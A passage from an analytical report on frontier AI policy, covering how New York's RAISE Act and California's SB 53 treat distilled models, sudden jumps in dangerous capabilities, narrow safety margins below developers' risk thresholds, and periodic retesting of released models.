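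The case for a closed model would be simpler, though not perfect. Haiku 5.5 scored below Opus 5 on most of Anthropic's tests, but its RNA result would be an exception to the second condition if the assessor considered that test relevant. Anthropic could then argue that the gain was too narrow to increase the risk, since Haiku couldn't turn its predictions into useful designs.

### New York and California

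New York at first took nearly the opposite approach, treating distillation from a frontier model as a reason to regulate the student. Its RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model partly as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the definition also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The student also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the definition gave no test of similarity.

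The final law has no such provision. The governor signed the original bill in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and a cost threshold, and aligned the definition with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also concludes that the final definition does not cover distilled models.

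California's SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that the law's count includes fine-tuning. In both states, a distilled model would still be covered if its own training passed the threshold. Small students fall far below it. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 4-billion-parameter model like Qwen3-4B on 36 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold. On a plain reading of the definitions, the computing used to train a teacher doesn't count toward the total for a student trained only on the teacher's outputs.

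Both laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company that distils a leading model would avoid those duties in any case.

The deleted clause would probably have covered few student models. Alibaba's on-policy distillation of Qwen3-8B took 1,800 GPU hours, which would cost $18,000 even at $10 an hour. Generating the teacher's text costs extra, but the total for most students in the published experiments would still be far below $5 million. Retention would also have been hard to measure. DeepSeek's 1.5B student kept 86% of R1's score on one mathematics test and 36% on another, and the law gave no way to decide whether those results count as "similar". A rule based on direct tests of dangerous skills would avoid both problems but would require someone to run the tests.

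### Safety margins and repeated tests

All these inferences assume that ability changes slowly enough for a test to give warning. A step change could take a model past a threshold that its predecessor was well below. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported a step change in everyday usefulness, saying that Fable could suddenly help with work for which earlier models had not been worth using.

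OpenAI's cyber results suggest that dangerous abilities can change as quickly. In July 2026, the company placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's best model could break 1 of the 22 targets on Sandbox Bench before the change and 10 after it. OpenAI identified the change before releasing Astra to the public, so its assessments worked as a check on that model. But nobody could have forecast a score of 10 from a score of 1. There may be more warning for small models, since they tend to reach a given level after larger ones do, though distilling a student from Astra could shorten the delay.

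Developers respond partly by acting before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers on its tacit knowledge test, which raised GPT-5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used", and gives this as a reason for stronger safeguards and a gradual release. The EU's Code also calls for a margin for measurement error and missing information when developers compare a model with its reference. Anthropic adopted a "temporarily wider safety margin" for Opus 5.5, but this concerned attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, not the model's test scores.

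Some models score only slightly below developers' risk thresholds. On ProtocolQA, GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.4 log-odds below OpenAI's threshold and GPT-6 Luna was 0.8 below. Haiku 4.5 was about 0.5 below Anthropic's threshold for autonomy. By comparison, majority voting raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's 7B student by 1.4 log-odds, and light reinforcement learning raised the SEC-bench Pro score of OpenAI's distilled student by 3.4.

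That comparison exaggerates the problem for a well-trained commercial model. Further training can improve a newly distilled model much more than one its developer has already trained extensively, and OpenAI's worst-case training barely improved gpt-oss on professional hacking exercises. Users of a closed model also can't retrain it freely. But for a newly distilled model that anyone can download, a margin of half a unit of log-odds is too small. Its developer should either measure the effect of further training or set the threshold several units lower.

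The other response is to test more often. OpenAI reassessed GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna when it updated them a month after release, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that their ratings and safeguards stayed the same. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports on all its models and must explain how any "significantly more capable" new model changes the latest report.

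That trigger would miss many small models, which are rarely more capable than the developer's best. A small model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights, for example when someone publishes a better set of tools or its price falls. If retesting shows that a closed model has become more dangerous, the developer can add safeguards. If the model is downloadable, the developer can warn people but can't recall the copies, so the margin has to be wide enough on the day of release.
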